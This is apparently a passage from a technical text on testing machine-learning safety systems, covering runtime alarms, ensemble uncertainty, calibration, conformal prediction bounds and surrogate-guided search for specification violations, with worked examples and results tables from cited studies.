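Alarm A scores best on every measure of error detection but is useless for safety. An ensemble can behave like alarm A if its members disagree about distant obstacles in fog but all slightly overestimate the distance to obstacles near the stopping limit.

A tester who is looking for violations can use scores that count them directly:

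- The share of violations found is the number the method flags, divided by all violations in the test set.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of safe inputs that the method flags.
- The share of the unsafe region covered comes from dividing the input region into small cells and counting in how many of the unsafe cells the search has found a violation.
- The number of violations found per simulation measures how efficiently a search uses expensive runs.

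Random testing of the car that brakes at 5 m/s² would find about one violation in 400 simulations. A search that repeatedly tested starts near 40 metres and 20 metres per second could find a violation in almost every simulation, but it would cover very little of the unsafe region. Testers can compute the share of violations found and the share of the unsafe region covered only on a benchmark whose violations they already know, for instance from simulating a fine grid of starts.

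Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues define three measures for alarms that act during operation. Safety gain is the hazard that the alarm removes, residual hazard is what remains, and availability cost is the part of the mission that the system loses to the alarm. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, describes how testers can estimate such effects by running the same simulated scenarios with and without the alarm.

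Guerin and colleagues tested an alarm for a car that meets a pedestrian stepping out between parked cars. The alarm stopped the car if the image contrast was too low or if detected objects appeared implausibly between frames. In 53 runs with various image faults, it caught about three quarters of the detector's errors, with an availability cost of 0.065. When they counted accidents instead, it prevented only half of the roughly eight that occurred without it, and the availability cost rose to 0.80 because a single alarm ended the run.

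The measures may not concern safety, despite their names. Dario and colleagues use the same three measures for runway detection, but they judge each image separately and count every missing or badly placed runway outline as a failure. A high safety gain then means that the alarm caught many detection errors, whether or not those errors would have affected the landing.

### Both kinds of score for one uncertainty method

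*Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2022) reports both kinds of score for the same uncertainty-based monitors. A network labels every pixel of an aerial image, and the drone ranks landing zones that appear free of roads, cars and buildings. A monitor checks the zones in order, and the drone takes the first that passes. If none passes, the drone opens a parachute where it is.

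The basic monitor runs the network again on a full-resolution image of the zone. One variant adds an uncertainty rule, which rejects a zone if, at any pixel, the network gives a safe category and an unsafe one, such as tree and road, more than 25 percent probability each. Another adds Monte Carlo dropout with ten passes and replaces each probability with the mean plus three standard deviations. The table shows the results on 70 images with pixels shifted to imitate a camera fault. F1 combines precision and recall at rejecting unsafe zones. Safety gain is the reduction in the true hazard of the final landing place, on a scale where a zone with any road, car or building scores 1 and all others score at most 0.5.

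| Monitor | F1 | Unsafe zones rejected | Safe zones rejected | Safety gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-resolution check | 0.729 | 69.5% | 14.1% | 0.134 |
| With dropout | 0.730 | 69.9% | 14.3% | 0.124 |
| With uncertainty rule | 0.738 | 80.8% | 25.4% | 0.053 |
| With both | 0.739 | 82.1% | 26.7% | 0.053 |

The monitor with both additions has the best F1, but less than half the safety gain of the basic check. The uncertainty rule catches more unsafe zones but also rejects a quarter of the safe ones. These false alarms are hazardous because they can force the drone to land in a worse zone or use its parachute, perhaps above a road.

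The rule sometimes did harm, but on images with altered brightness it raised F1 from 0.863 to 0.870 and safety gain from 0.144 to 0.164. Dropout alone made little difference, possibly because the network had only two dropout layers, and it increased the monitoring time per image from about 2 to 36 seconds. None of these monitors was a deep ensemble, so the evidence for ensembles is indirect. But even though F1 in this study concerns unsafe zones rather than mislabelled pixels, it ranked the monitors differently from safety gain.

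### When a counterexample is not a real fault

A verifier can return an input that violates the formal property even though an expert would find nothing wrong with the network's answer. This happens with local robustness, which requires a network to give the same label to every image within a small distance of a given one. A handwritten 0 may already look a little like a 6, and a slight change can make "6" a reasonable reading. The new label still violates the property, because the property makes no exception for ambiguous images.

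Afzal, Gupta and colleagues used an ensemble instead of an expert to sort such cases in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (2025). They ran α,β-CROWN on networks for handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10), then ran each counterexample through 9 other digit classifiers or 13 other photograph classifiers. A label counted as acceptable if at least 3 of the 9, or 4 of the 13, predicted it. They classed a counterexample as a false positive if the tested network's label for it was acceptable.

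The ensemble classed 48 of 695 counterexamples (6.9 percent) as false positives for one digit network and 12 of 615 (1.95 percent) for one photograph network. The paper presents these as the rates for the two datasets, but pooling all the networks and settings in its results gives 5.7 percent for digits and 3.4 percent for photographs.

Afzal and colleagues also checked the counterexamples for these two networks by hand. The table compares the ensemble's decisions with theirs.

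| | Digit network | Photograph network |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples | 695 | 615 |
| False positives according to the ensemble | 48 | 12 |
| Of these, real faults according to people | 13 | 4 |
| False positives that the ensemble missed | 44 | 27 |
| False positives according to people | 79 (11.4%) | 35 (5.7%) |

The 12.86 percent reported for the digit network does not match the paper's own counts. By those counts, the ensemble identified fewer than half of the ambiguous digits and fewer than a quarter of the ambiguous photographs. It also wrongly ruled out 17 real faults across the two networks. These mistakes are more serious for a safety engineer because each one removes a real fault from the list of things to fix.

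The ensemble was more useful for rewriting the property before the search. Afzal and colleagues let the digit network give any label that the ensemble accepted for the original image, and used the verifier to search for a counterexample with a label outside that set. By their manual count, false positives fell from 79 to 22, or 3.2 percent of the counterexamples, and real faults rose from 616 to 660. For some images where the verifier had stopped at an ambiguous digit, it now continued until it found a clear misclassification.

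In the search for violations, disagreement among surrogates about the wet slope means the tester needs more data. Here, when several classifiers give the same digit different labels, the image may have no single correct label, and the specification needs to change.

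## What calibration has to mean for a safety specification

Suppose the members' predictions for one starting state of the braking car have a standard deviation of 0.4 metres. The true margin may be 0.1 metres from their average or 4 metres from it, and only a comparison with real errors can show which is typical. *UNIQ* (2026), a method for training controllers on recorded data, has the same problem across tasks, because the same disagreement corresponds to different degrees of unfamiliarity when reward scales differ. Calibration makes the spread interpretable by matching it to the observed frequency of errors. For a safety specification, the tester also needs to know which inputs produce those errors.

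### Comparing stated uncertainty with real errors

A classifier is overconfident if, for example, it gives a group of starts a 10 percent chance of failure and 20 percent of them fail. A common correction is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a single number, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. The engineer picks the temperature that gives the lowest loss on held-out data. If the raw scores for "safe" and "unsafe" differ by 4, the network gives "safe" a probability of 98.2 percent. A temperature of 2 lowers this to 88.1 percent.

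With two classes, temperature scaling doesn't change how a network ranks the starts by risk, so it can't move an overlooked violation up the list. It matters for an alarm with a fixed threshold, such as the 0.1 percent that applies when a missed violation is 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm. Checking calibration at that level takes many runs, because only about one start in 1,000 should fail. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that this kind of rescaling corrects confidence only on data like the held-out set.

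For numerical predictions, the usual check is coverage, the share of cases in which the true value falls inside the predicted range. If the errors are normally distributed and the spread has the right size, a band of two standard deviations on either side of the prediction contains the true margin about 95 percent of the time. If coverage is lower, the engineer can multiply every spread by a constant *c*. For normally distributed errors, the best-fitting value is given by

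*c*² = average of (error/spread)² over the held-out runs.

If errors are typically three times the ensemble's spread, multiplying the spread by three corrects for this, so 0.4 metres becomes 1.2 metres. But a single factor can't correct an ensemble whose spread is ten times too small on some inputs and about right on others.

### A crash-simulation test of ensemble error bands

*Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (Chavare, 2026) measured the coverage of such bands for a steel bumper beam hitting a barrier. Each 15-minute simulation used a different pair of thicknesses for the beam's two parts. Chavare trained ten networks on 85 simulations to predict how far each point of the beam moves over 101 time steps. Another network with the same architecture used Monte Carlo dropout, with learned dropout rates and 50 passes per prediction. The coverage test used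 one point on the front of the beam in five held-out simulations.

The ensemble was more accurate than dropout, with an average error of 2.9 percent against 4.5 percent. But its bands contained the simulator's result, taken as the true value, at only 42.2 percent of time steps, when the target was about 95 percent. The dropout bands contained it at every step. The table lists the five simulations by the thickness of one part.

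| Thickness (mm) | Ensemble coverage | Ensemble band width (mm) | Dropout coverage | Dropout band width (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.699 | 5% | 2.4 | 100% | 14.5 |
| 1.999 | 6% | 3.7 | 100% | 14.3 |
| 2.618 | 65% | 10.0 | 100% | 15.3 |
| 2.773 | 67% | 11.1 | 100% | 14.1 |
| 2.788 | 67% | 11.1 | 100% | 12.6 |

In the two simulations with the thinnest parts, nine members agreed almost exactly but shared an error, so the true value was nearly always outside their narrow band. Chavare attributes the wider bands in the other three simulations to the tenth member, which had trained badly. Thickness may be another reason, because all three are above the range of 1.4 to 2.6 millimetres that the study gives for it. If that range is right, the ensemble disagreed more about unfamiliar designs, but not by enough to cover its errors.

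The dropout bands had nearly the same width in all five simulations, so they gave little indication of which designs were hard to predict. The test covers 505 time steps, but an error at one step usually persists at the next, so the evidence is closer to five observations than to 505. This is too little to rank the two methods in general, but it shows that an ensemble can be both accurate and badly overconfident, because its spread does not include errors that the members share.

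### A lower bound on the margin

Conformal prediction doesn't assume that the spread is right or that errors follow a normal distribution. It sets the width of the range from the errors that a trained model makes on held-out runs. A tester who worries about violations only needs protection against margins that are lower than predicted, so a one-sided bound is enough. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe a general procedure called split conformal prediction. For a lower bound on the margin, it works as follows:

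1. Train the surrogate on some of the simulated runs, and keep *n* others for calibration.
2. For each calibration run, compute the score, which is the predicted margin minus the true margin. A positive score means that the surrogate was too optimistic.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the *k*th, where *k* is (1 − *α*)(*n* + 1), rounded up, and *α* is the error rate that the tester accepts. Call this score *q*.
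4. For a new start, subtract *q* from the predicted margin to get the lower bound.

With 199 calibration runs and *α* = 0.05, *k* is 0.95 × 200 = 190. Suppose the 190th smallest score is 1.8 metres. A start with a predicted margin of 2.5 metres then has a lower bound of 0.7 metres. If the predicted margin is 1.5 metres, the bound is −0.3 metres, so the tester can't clear that start without simulating it.

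The bound holds exactly when the new run's score is no larger than *q*. If no two scores are equal and the new run comes from the same source as the calibration runs, its score is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the combined order. The score is no larger than *q* when it takes one of the first *k* places, which happens with probability *k*/(*n* + 1). Since *k* is at least (1 − *α*)(*n* + 1), this probability is at least 1 − *α*.

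The extra 1 matters most in small samples. With 20 runs, the ordinary 95 percent quantile is the 19th smallest score, which gives coverage of 19/21, or 90.5 percent. The corrected formula selects the 20th and gives 95.2 percent.

The argument works for any surrogate, because a poor one only produces a large *q* and low bounds. It does require exchangeability, meaning that every order of the calibration runs and the new run is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this, but successive time steps of a single run do not, because each depends on the one before. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) therefore computes one score for each whole run and makes the runs independent. The margin fits this approach because it is already a single number per run.

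If *k* is larger than *n*, no calibration score is large enough and the lower bound is minus infinity. A finite bound needs at least 19 runs for 95 percent coverage, 99 for 99 percent and 999 for 99.9 percent. With one score for each of the five held-out bumper simulations, conformal prediction could guarantee at most 5/6 coverage, or about 83 percent, with a finite bound.

The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the tester might have drawn. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025) uses a one-sided bound to decide when a safety controller should take over, and notes that coverage with a particular calibration set can be lower. For 199 runs, coverage varies around 95 percent with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, if the runs are independent,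 a slightly stricter quantile protects against low coverage. By using the 195th smallest score instead of the 190th, the tester can be at least 95 percent confident that coverage is 95 percent or more.

### Making the bound depend on disagreement

So far, the method subtracts the same 1.8 metres from every prediction. The five surrogates predicted an average margin of 4.3 metres on the dry road and 2 metres on the wet slope, so both starts would have a positive lower bound. But on the wet slope the individual predictions ranged from −3 to 6 metres. To take this into account, the tester divides each score by the standard deviation *s* of the members' predictions:

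score = (predicted margin − true margin)/*s*

lower bound = predicted margin − *q* × *s*

Now *q* is the number of standard deviations to subtract. Suppose the calibration runs cover the same mix of roads as later drives and give *q* = 1.5. On the dry road, where *s* is 0.17 metres, the lower bound is 4.0 metres. On the wet slope, where *s* is 3.3 metres, it is about −3 metres.

Average coverage is at least 95 percent even if the spread is unrelated to the errors, because the argument about ranks holds for any score that the tester fixes before calibration. But an uninformative spread makes the bounds less useful. When the members agree on a wrong answer, as in the runs with the thinnest bumper parts, dividing by the tiny spread produces a huge score. If there are enough such runs, *q* rises and the bounds become very low for every start, including those where the spread was about right.

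A tiny spread can produce a large score even when the error is harmless. An error of 0.2 metres divided by a spread of 0.02 metres gives a score of 10. *Data-Driven Modeling of Molten Chloride Corrosion Using Static Test Data* (2026) adds a constant, the median spread of its four-member ensemble, to the spread before dividing. In the example above, a constant of 0.5 metres would reduce the score to 0.38. A larger constant makes the bounds less sensitive to disagreement.

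### Why average coverage is not enough

Suppose 200 of 10,000 starts violate the specification. A lower bound on the margin with 95 percent coverage may be too high for 500 starts, including all 200 violations. Coverage would then be 97 percent among the safe starts and zero among the unsafe ones. The bound is particularly likely to fail on violations because they are rare in the training data and have unusually low margins, which a surrogate whose predictions lean towards the average will overestimate.

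The tester could demand higher coverage. Suppose the bound may be too high for at most 5 percent of the violations, or 10 starts. Coverage alone can guarantee this only if the bound fails on at most 10 of the 10,000 starts. That requires 99.9 percent coverage and at least 999 calibration runs. With exactly 999 runs, *q* is the largest calibration score, and the bounds may be too low to clear many starts.

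The tester can also calibrate on violations alone. The tester collects *m* held-out runs that violate the specification and sorts their predicted margins from lowest to highest. The threshold is the *k*th margin, where *k* is 0.95(*m* + 1) rounded up, and the tester flags every start with a predicted margin at or below it. By the same argument about ranks, this rule catches a new violation with probability at least 95 percent. It needs at least 19 violating runs, which take about 950 random simulations to find if 2 percent of starts fail. It may also flag many safe starts, because the guarantee does not limit false alarms.

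Average coverage can hide similar differences between road types. If one start in six is on ice, coverage of 99 percent elsewhere and 75 percent on ice still averages 95 percent. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that computing a separate *q* from each group's calibration runs gives every group at least the target coverage. A group with too few runs gets a bound of minus infinity, so the tester can't clear any of its starts.

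The groups can also depend on the predicted margin, since small errors matter most near the limit. If most calibration runs have large margins, a common *q* mostly reflects those runs and may be too small for starts near the limit. A separate group for predicted margins below 2 metres solves this problem if the tester simulates enough random starts in that group.

Ideally, the bound would have 95 percent coverage at every start. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that no method can usefully guarantee this for continuous inputs without further assumptions about the data, because it would have to return an infinitely wide range at least 95 percent of the time. Almost no calibration run has exactly the same speed and distance as the new start, and without such assumptions the margins at nearby starts need not resemble the margin at the new start. The tester therefore has to settle for average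 coverage within groups of starts, and a group with 95 percent coverage can still contain a small region where the bound usually fails.

### When conditions change after calibration

*When Environments Shift* (2026) lists changes in traffic density, visibility and social norms among the reasons a guarantee from earlier data may stop holding. After such a change, the new runs are no longer exchangeable with the calibration runs. The available remedy depends on what the tester knows about the change.

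If only the mix of inputs changes, the tester can reweight the calibration runs. Suppose 10 percent of the calibration runs were on wet roads, but 40 percent of later drives will be. Each wet run gets a weight of 4 and each dry run a weight of 2/3. The tester then computes *q* from the weighted scores. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) use such weights in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* when learning rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions over time such as "always stay 2 metres away". They estimate the weights from data and base the scores on the margin. Reweighting can't help if the calibration set contains no wet runs, or if worn tyres change the margin for the same start.

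A tester who knows only the maximum size of the change can use a stricter quantile. Suppose no event's probability changes by more than 3 percentage points under the new conditions. A bound that used to fail in 2 percent of cases will then fail in at most 5 percent, so calibrating for 98 percent coverage guarantees at least 95 percent. If probabilities could change by 5 points or more, this approach can't guarantee 95 percent coverage.

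*Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes a version for predicted paths, which finds the lowest margin of any path within the enlarged range and triggers a safety override if that margin is negative. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) handles distribution shift in systems with several agents. It also cites an alternative to conformal methods that uses imprecise neural networks to guide the choice of samples.

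*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) tested conformal alarms in two driving simulations. In one, a small racing car had to avoid corridor walls while some of its 21 laser distance readings were missing or noisy. In the other, a race car met up to five other vehicles after training with only one. The alarm predicted the margin for the next five time steps and sounded if the lower bound was negative. The target coverage was 90 percent, but the estimated shift exceeded the entire 10 percent error allowance. Ordinary conformal prediction and the stricter, robust version both missed the target in nearly all cases.

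Lin and colleagues instead recommend adaptive conformal prediction, which adjusts the accepted error rate *α* during operation. Once the true margin for a step is known, the method sets

new *α* = old *α* + 0.005 × (0.1 − *e*),

where *e* is 1 if the bound was too high and 0 otherwise. Each miss lowers *α* by 0.0045, which makes later bounds more cautious, and each success raises it by 0.0005. Whatever happens to the conditions, average coverage over *T* steps is at least 0.9 − 21/*T*. This amounts to 89 percent over 2,100 steps, but only 79.5 percent over 200, the longest run in the corridor. The misses may also cluster just before a collision.

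Each entry in the table gives the share of violations that the alarm caught, followed by the share of alarms that were correct.

| Method | Five laser readings missing | Strong noise | Five other vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction without a bound | 48% / 100% | 79% / 97% | 82% / 71% |
| Ordinary conformal | 56% / 85% | 90% / 79% | 90% / 67% |
| Robust conformal | 45% / 87% | 63% / 87% | 77% / 71% |
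| Adaptive conformal | 56% / 92% | 96% / 61% | 97% / 54% |
| Adaptive with retraining | 94% / 76% | 98% / 79% | 98% / 59% |

With five readings missing, adaptive conformal prediction kept its coverage guarantee but caught only 56 percent of violations, no more than the ordinary method. A bound can therefore have the promised coverage and still miss almost half of the violations, in a realistic simulation as well as in the invented example of 10,000 starts. Retraining the predictor on runs where it had made large errors raised the share caught to 94 percent. The robust method caught fewer violations than the ordinary one, which is surprising because a stricter quantile should produce more alarms. Its results varied widely over the ten trials.

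### When a search selects the inputs

Coverage can also fail when the tester selects an input because of its prediction. Suppose a tester compares 1,000 brake settings that all have a true margin of 1 metre, and the surrogate's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The highest prediction will be about 4.2 metres, because it comes from the setting that the surrogate overestimates most. The 95 percent lower bound is 1.6 metres below the prediction, so for this setting it is about 2.6 metres, well above the true margin. Bounds calculated this way hold for about 950 of the settings, but almost certainly not for the one with the highest prediction.

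A search for low predicted margins also picks out large errors, but simulating those starts exposes the false alarms and wastes only a few runs. A search for high margins is riskier because the tester may never simulate the start it selects. Clearing starts as safe also selects among them. If the tester clears only 1,000 of the 10,000 starts and these include all 200 violations, one cleared start in five is unsafe despite 95 percent coverage overall.

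*Confidence on the Focal* (2024) demonstrates the problem using a rule that selects hospital patients by their predicted time in intensive care, subject to a budget. Ordinary conformal ranges were overconfident for the selected patients. The paper's method calibrates each range only on patients the same rule would also have selected, which restored the promised coverage.

Other methods limit the number of wrong selections directly. *Revamping Conformal Selection With Optimal Power* (2025) explains that these methods usually rely on a conformal p-value for each candidate. For the braking car, the p-value is the smallest *α* at which the lower bound is above zero. The tester then clears only starts with small enough p-values. The cutoff is stricter than it would be for a single start, to account for the number of candidates.

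Choosing among surrogates can also introduce selection bias. A tester might calibrate several ensembles on the same runs and keep the one with the narrowest ranges, which may be narrow partly by luck. According to *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection* (2024), the loss of coverage is small if the logarithm of twice the number of models is much smaller than the number of calibration runs. For ten ensembles that logarithm is about 3, so the loss is small with a thousand runs. Choosing the ensemble on one part of the data and calibrating it on another avoids the bias completely, but leaves fewer runs for each step.

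### What runs without a violation can prove

Using a calibrated bound can itself cause a distribution shift. Tabbara and colleagues use theirs to decide when the safety controller takes over, so the system visits different states from those in the calibration runs. They therefore test the finished system again from new random starts and record the lowest margin in each run.

If 300 such runs are all safe, the upper limit on the violation rate is about 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. This limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), from the formula that Marzari and colleagues use for statistical verification. One violation among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6 percent.

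The argument about ranks gives a chance of 1/301, or 0.33 percent, that the next run has a lower margin than all 300 earlier ones. This is lower than the 1 percent limit because it is an average over all the sets of 300 runs that the tester might have drawn, while the limit allows for an unusually lucky set. Even a 1 percent limit is weak for a car that brakes often, since a million approaches could include up to 10,000 violations. If engineers change the controller after the test, they need fresh runs to support the same claim about the new version.

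## Choosing which inputs to test next

Random runs can put an upper bound on how common violations are, but they find violations slowly. If one starting condition in 400 leads to a violation of the specification and each simulation takes ten minutes, random testing will take almost three days, on average, to find the first violation. Testers can shorten this time by training an ensemble of surrogates on the results of earlier runs and using it to choose the next one.

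### The testing loop

1. Simulate a few dozen starts spread over the whole input region, and record the margin of each.
2. Train an ensemble of surrogates to predict the margin from the starting conditions.
3. Predict the margins of many untested starts, say 100,000, and use a scoring rule to turn the members' predictions for each start into one number.
4. Simulate the start with the best score and record its true margin.
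5. Add this run to the training data, retrain the ensemble and go back to step 3, until the time for simulations runs out.

Step 3 takes seconds with small networks, whereas simulating 100,000 starts at ten minutes each would take almost two years. The simulator always computes the true margin in step 4, so a bad surrogate can't create a false violation, though it can waste runs or steer the search away from a real violation.

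Retraining after every run can be slow, so testers often simulate several starts per round. The ten best-scoring starts tend to be close together, so a run from one would show what happens from most of the others. Testers therefore learn more by taking starts from different parts of the region, or by choosing each with a different rule.

### Query by committee and level-set estimation

Testing inputs on which learners disagree goes back to query by committee, which Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed in 1992. The method trains several learners on the same examples, then selects the input on which they disagree most for labeling.

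Testing where the members' vote is closest can take far fewer runs than random testing, as an example with one input shows. Suppose that, from a fixed distance, the braking car fails above some unknown speed between 10 and 20 metres per second. Every member that fits the data places this limit between the fastest safe run and the slowest failed one. If the members' estimates are spread evenly over that interval, the vote is closest at the midpoint, and a run there halves the interval. Ten such runs shrink it from 10 metres per second to about 0.01. Random testing needs about 2,000 runs for the same precision because most random speeds fall outside the interval, where all members already agree.

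In this example the members only classify starts as "safe" or "unsafe", so they can disagree only near the limit. Surrogates that predict margins can also disagree by several metres about a start that they all predict to be safe. Level-set estimation deals with this problem by looking for the inputs where a function crosses a given value, which for a safety specification is a margin of zero.

### Four scoring rules

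As before, *μ̄* is the average of the members' predicted margins for a start and *s* their standard deviation, or spread. Four common rules choose the start with

- the largest spread, *s*;
- the lowest value of *μ̄* − 2*s*, a pessimistic estimate of the margin;
- the highest estimated probability of violation, Φ(−*μ̄*/*s*);
- the highest straddle score, 1.96*s* − |*μ̄*|, which comes from level-set estimation.

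The straddle score is positive exactly when the range from *μ̄* − 1.96*s* to *μ̄* + 1.96*s* includes zero. For a nonzero threshold *t*, |*μ̄* − *t*| replaces |*μ̄*|. The table applies the rules to four invented starts, with each rule's choice in bold.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted margins (m) | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 9, 4, 12, 6, 14 | 0.4, −0.3, 0.6, −0.2, 0.5 | −1.0, −1.1, −0.9, −1.0, −1.0 |
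| Average (m) | 2.0 | 9.0 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| Spread (m) | 0.06 | **3.69** | 0.37 | 0.06 |
| Average minus 2 spreads (m) | 1.87 | 1.62 | −0.55 | **−1.13** |
| Probability of violation | under 0.1% | 0.7% | 30% | **over 99.9%** |
| Straddle score (m) | −1.88 | −1.77 | **0.53** | −0.88 |

The largest-spread rule picks B, although every member predicts that B is safe by at least 4 metres. The straddle rule picks C, where three members predict a safe stop and two predict a violation. The other two rules pick D, where every member predicts a violation and the predictions hardly differ. Disagreement shows where more data would improve the surrogates most, but the tester also needs the predicted margin to see where violations are likely.

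The best choice depends on what the tester wants from the next run. Simulating D will probably confirm a violation, which is useful if nobody has found one yet. But a rule that picks D will then tend to pick its neighbours and confirm the same fault repeatedly. Simulating C shows which side of the limit it lies on, which helps to map the edge of the unsafe region. Simulating B mostly makes the surrogates more accurate about a start that is probably safe. However, the members disagree about B because they have little data there, and all five could be wrong. If the unsafe region has a second part that no member predicts, a search that only tests starts like C and D may never reach it.

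The choice also depends on calibration. Suppose the surrogates' errors on held-out runs are typically 1.5 times the spread, so the tester multiplies every spread by 1.5. B's straddle score rises to 1.84 and C's to 0.90, so the straddle rule now picks B. The pessimistic estimate for B falls to −2.1 metres, below D's −1.2, so the rule that picks the lowest pessimistic estimate also switches to B. A factor of 1.4 is enough for both switches, and the spread of five members has a typical sampling error of 35 percent. The rules that pick the largest spread and the highest probability of violation still choose B and D, respectively.

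A search can also rank inputs without using disagreement. *RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) computes guaranteed bounds on the margin for whole groups of behaviours, discards the groups that are certainly safe, and uses the bounds to decide which remaining groups to search first.

### Gaussian processes as the alternative to an ensemble

A Gaussian process is a surrogate that gives a mean and a standard deviation for each input by formula, without training several members. It assumes that results at nearby inputs are similar, and a function called the kernel specifies how quickly the similarity fades with distance. With an exponential kernel and a single run whose result was *y*, the prediction at a distance *d* from that run is

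mean = *y* e^(−*d*/*ℓ*), standard deviation = *σ*₀ √(1 − e^(−2*d*/*ℓ*)),

where the engineer chooses the length *ℓ* and the largest standard deviation *σ*₀. The standard deviation is zero at the tested input and reaches 93 percent of *σ*₀ at a distance of *ℓ*.

The formula for the standard deviation does not include the result *y*. With a fixed kernel, this holds for any number of runs, so a Gaussian process has a high standard deviation wherever there are no tests nearby, whatever the results. Choosing inputs only by the largest standard deviation therefore spreads the tests over the region without taking the margins into account. The spread of a neural ensemble does depend on the results, because its members train on them.

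Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, use a Gaussian process in a loop like the one above. Some earlier methods fitted the process to a numerical output such as the margin, but theirs needs only a pass or a fail from each simulation. The process predicts a failure probability *f* with a standard deviation *σ*. The tester also supplies *p*, which describes how likely each input is in normal operation. Every round simulates three inputs, each chosen by a different rule:

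- Exploration takes the input with the highest *σw*.
- Boundary refinement takes the input with the highest (*f*(1 − *f*) + 0.1*σ*)*w*.
- Failure sampling draws an input at random from those where *f* + 0.1*σ* is at least 0.5, favouring inputs with a high *p* and a high predicted chance of failure.

The product *f*(1 − *f*) is largest when *f* is 0.5, so boundary refinement has much the same purpose as the straddle rule. In round *t*, the weight *w* is *p* raised to the power 1/(*αt*), where *α* is a constant, so the search begins with likely conditions and widens later. If *α* is 1, an input that is a hundredth as likely as another gets 1 percent of the other's weight in the first round and 63 percent in the tenth.

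### A direct comparison with random sampling

Moss and colleagues tested the loop on three artificial problems with two inputs each and known failure regions. They compared it with uniform random sampling and fitted the same Gaussian process to the results of both, so only the choice of inputs differed. The table shows averages over three runs of 999 simulations each. The error is the gap between the estimated and the true probability of failure in operation, as a percentage of the true value.

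| Problem | Tests that failed, random | Tests that failed, loop | Error, random | Error, loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One modelled on a runway detector | 34.2% | 58.5% | 26.0% | 0.7% |
| Two separate squares | 5.3% | 48.0% | 17.0% | 0.7% |
| Three separate smooth regions | 5.8% | 46.4% | 4.9% | 0.1% |

The loop found between 1.7 and 9 times as many failures as random sampling, with the largest gain where failures were rarest. On the third problem, it found many more failures than random sampling, but its estimate of how common they are was only about as accurate as one from a Sobol sequence, a fixed set of evenly spread points chosen without using any test results.

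Another experiment on the two squares separated the effects of the three rules. Each version used 90 simulations, and the results are averages over five runs. The last column gives the share of the input region that the surrogate labelled correctly.

| Rules used | Tests that failed | Error in failure probability | Region labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration only | 4.4% | 4.4% | 98.0% |
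| Boundary refinement only | 41.1% | 93.7% | 96.0% |
| Failure sampling only | 70.7% | 21.7% | 96.0% |
| All three | 29.8% | 3.6% | 97.8% |

In the longer experiment, exploration, the only rule driven by uncertainty alone, found failures about as rarely as random sampling. Yet it produced the most accurate map of the four and a good estimate of the failure probability. Failure sampling found sixteen times as many failures but estimated their probability much less accurately. Boundary refinement had an error of 93.7 percent. Moss and colleagues explain that it needs exploration to avoid concentrating on a single failure region.

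These results don't carry over directly to neural ensembles, because the spread of a neural ensemble changes with the margins. But the choice between B and D involves the same distinction between learning the map and finding failures.

### Testing a runway detector

Moss and colleagues also tested a neural network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. A flight simulator generated each image from two inputs, the angle of the approach (1 to 7 degrees) and the distance to the runway (0.1 to 4 nautical miles). A run failed if the network did not detect the runway. In normal operation the angle stays close to 3 degrees, with a standard deviation of half a degree.

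Of 999 simulated images, 571 were failures, and these formed several separate regions. The estimated probability of failure in normal operation was 0.58 percent and settled after just over 400 simulations. The estimate's error is unknown because nobody knows the true probability. At the estimated rate, 999 images drawn from normal operation would contain about six failures, though Moss and colleagues did not run that test.

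Comparing 571 with six exaggerates the benefit of the surrogate, because the search could also test unusual angles and distances, some of them too dangerous to fly. In the artificial problem with a failure region of similar shape, uniform random sampling over the whole input space produced failures in 34 percent of tests, compared with 59 percent for the loop. Much of the difference in the runway test may therefore come from allowing unusual conditions, although Moss and colleagues report that many of the failures occurred in relatively likely ones.

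The loop also works when the same input fails only some of the time. In one simulated task, an agent had to estimate its position from noisy observations and then stop near a target. The failure of interest was never stopping. This happened in 0.041 percent of 100,000 runs when starting points were drawn from normal operation, and in about 9 percent of the loop's runs.

The computing time for an exact fit of a Gaussian process rises with the cube of the number of runs, so twice as many runs take eight times as long. Adding inputs also increases the computation. To estimate the failure probability, Moss and colleagues evaluated the surrogate on a grid of 500 by 500 points. An equally fine grid in five inputs would have about 31 trillion points, so more inputs would require random sampling of the surrogate instead. An ensemble of neural networks handles large data sets more easily, but it requires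 training several networks and calibrating their spread.

### Searching for violations by a complete driving system

*Efficient Online Testing for DNN-Enabled Systems using Surrogate-Assisted and Many-Objective Optimization* (Ul Haq, Shin and Briand, 2022) combined disagreement with predicted violations to test Pylot, an open-source driving system made up of several neural networks. Pylot ran in CARLA, a detailed driving simulator in which each scenario took five to ten minutes. A scenario set the type of road, the route, the other vehicles, the density of pedestrians, the time of day and the weather. The six requirements were to keep to the centre of the lane, avoid other vehicles, avoid pedestrians, avoid fixed objects, obey traffic rules and arrive in time.

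For each requirement that the search had not yet violated, the method, called SAMOTA, trained an ensemble of three different models on all earlier simulations. The members were a Gaussian process, a quadratic polynomial and a small neural network. The ensemble's prediction was a weighted average, in which a member with training error *eᵢ* among *k* members had the weight

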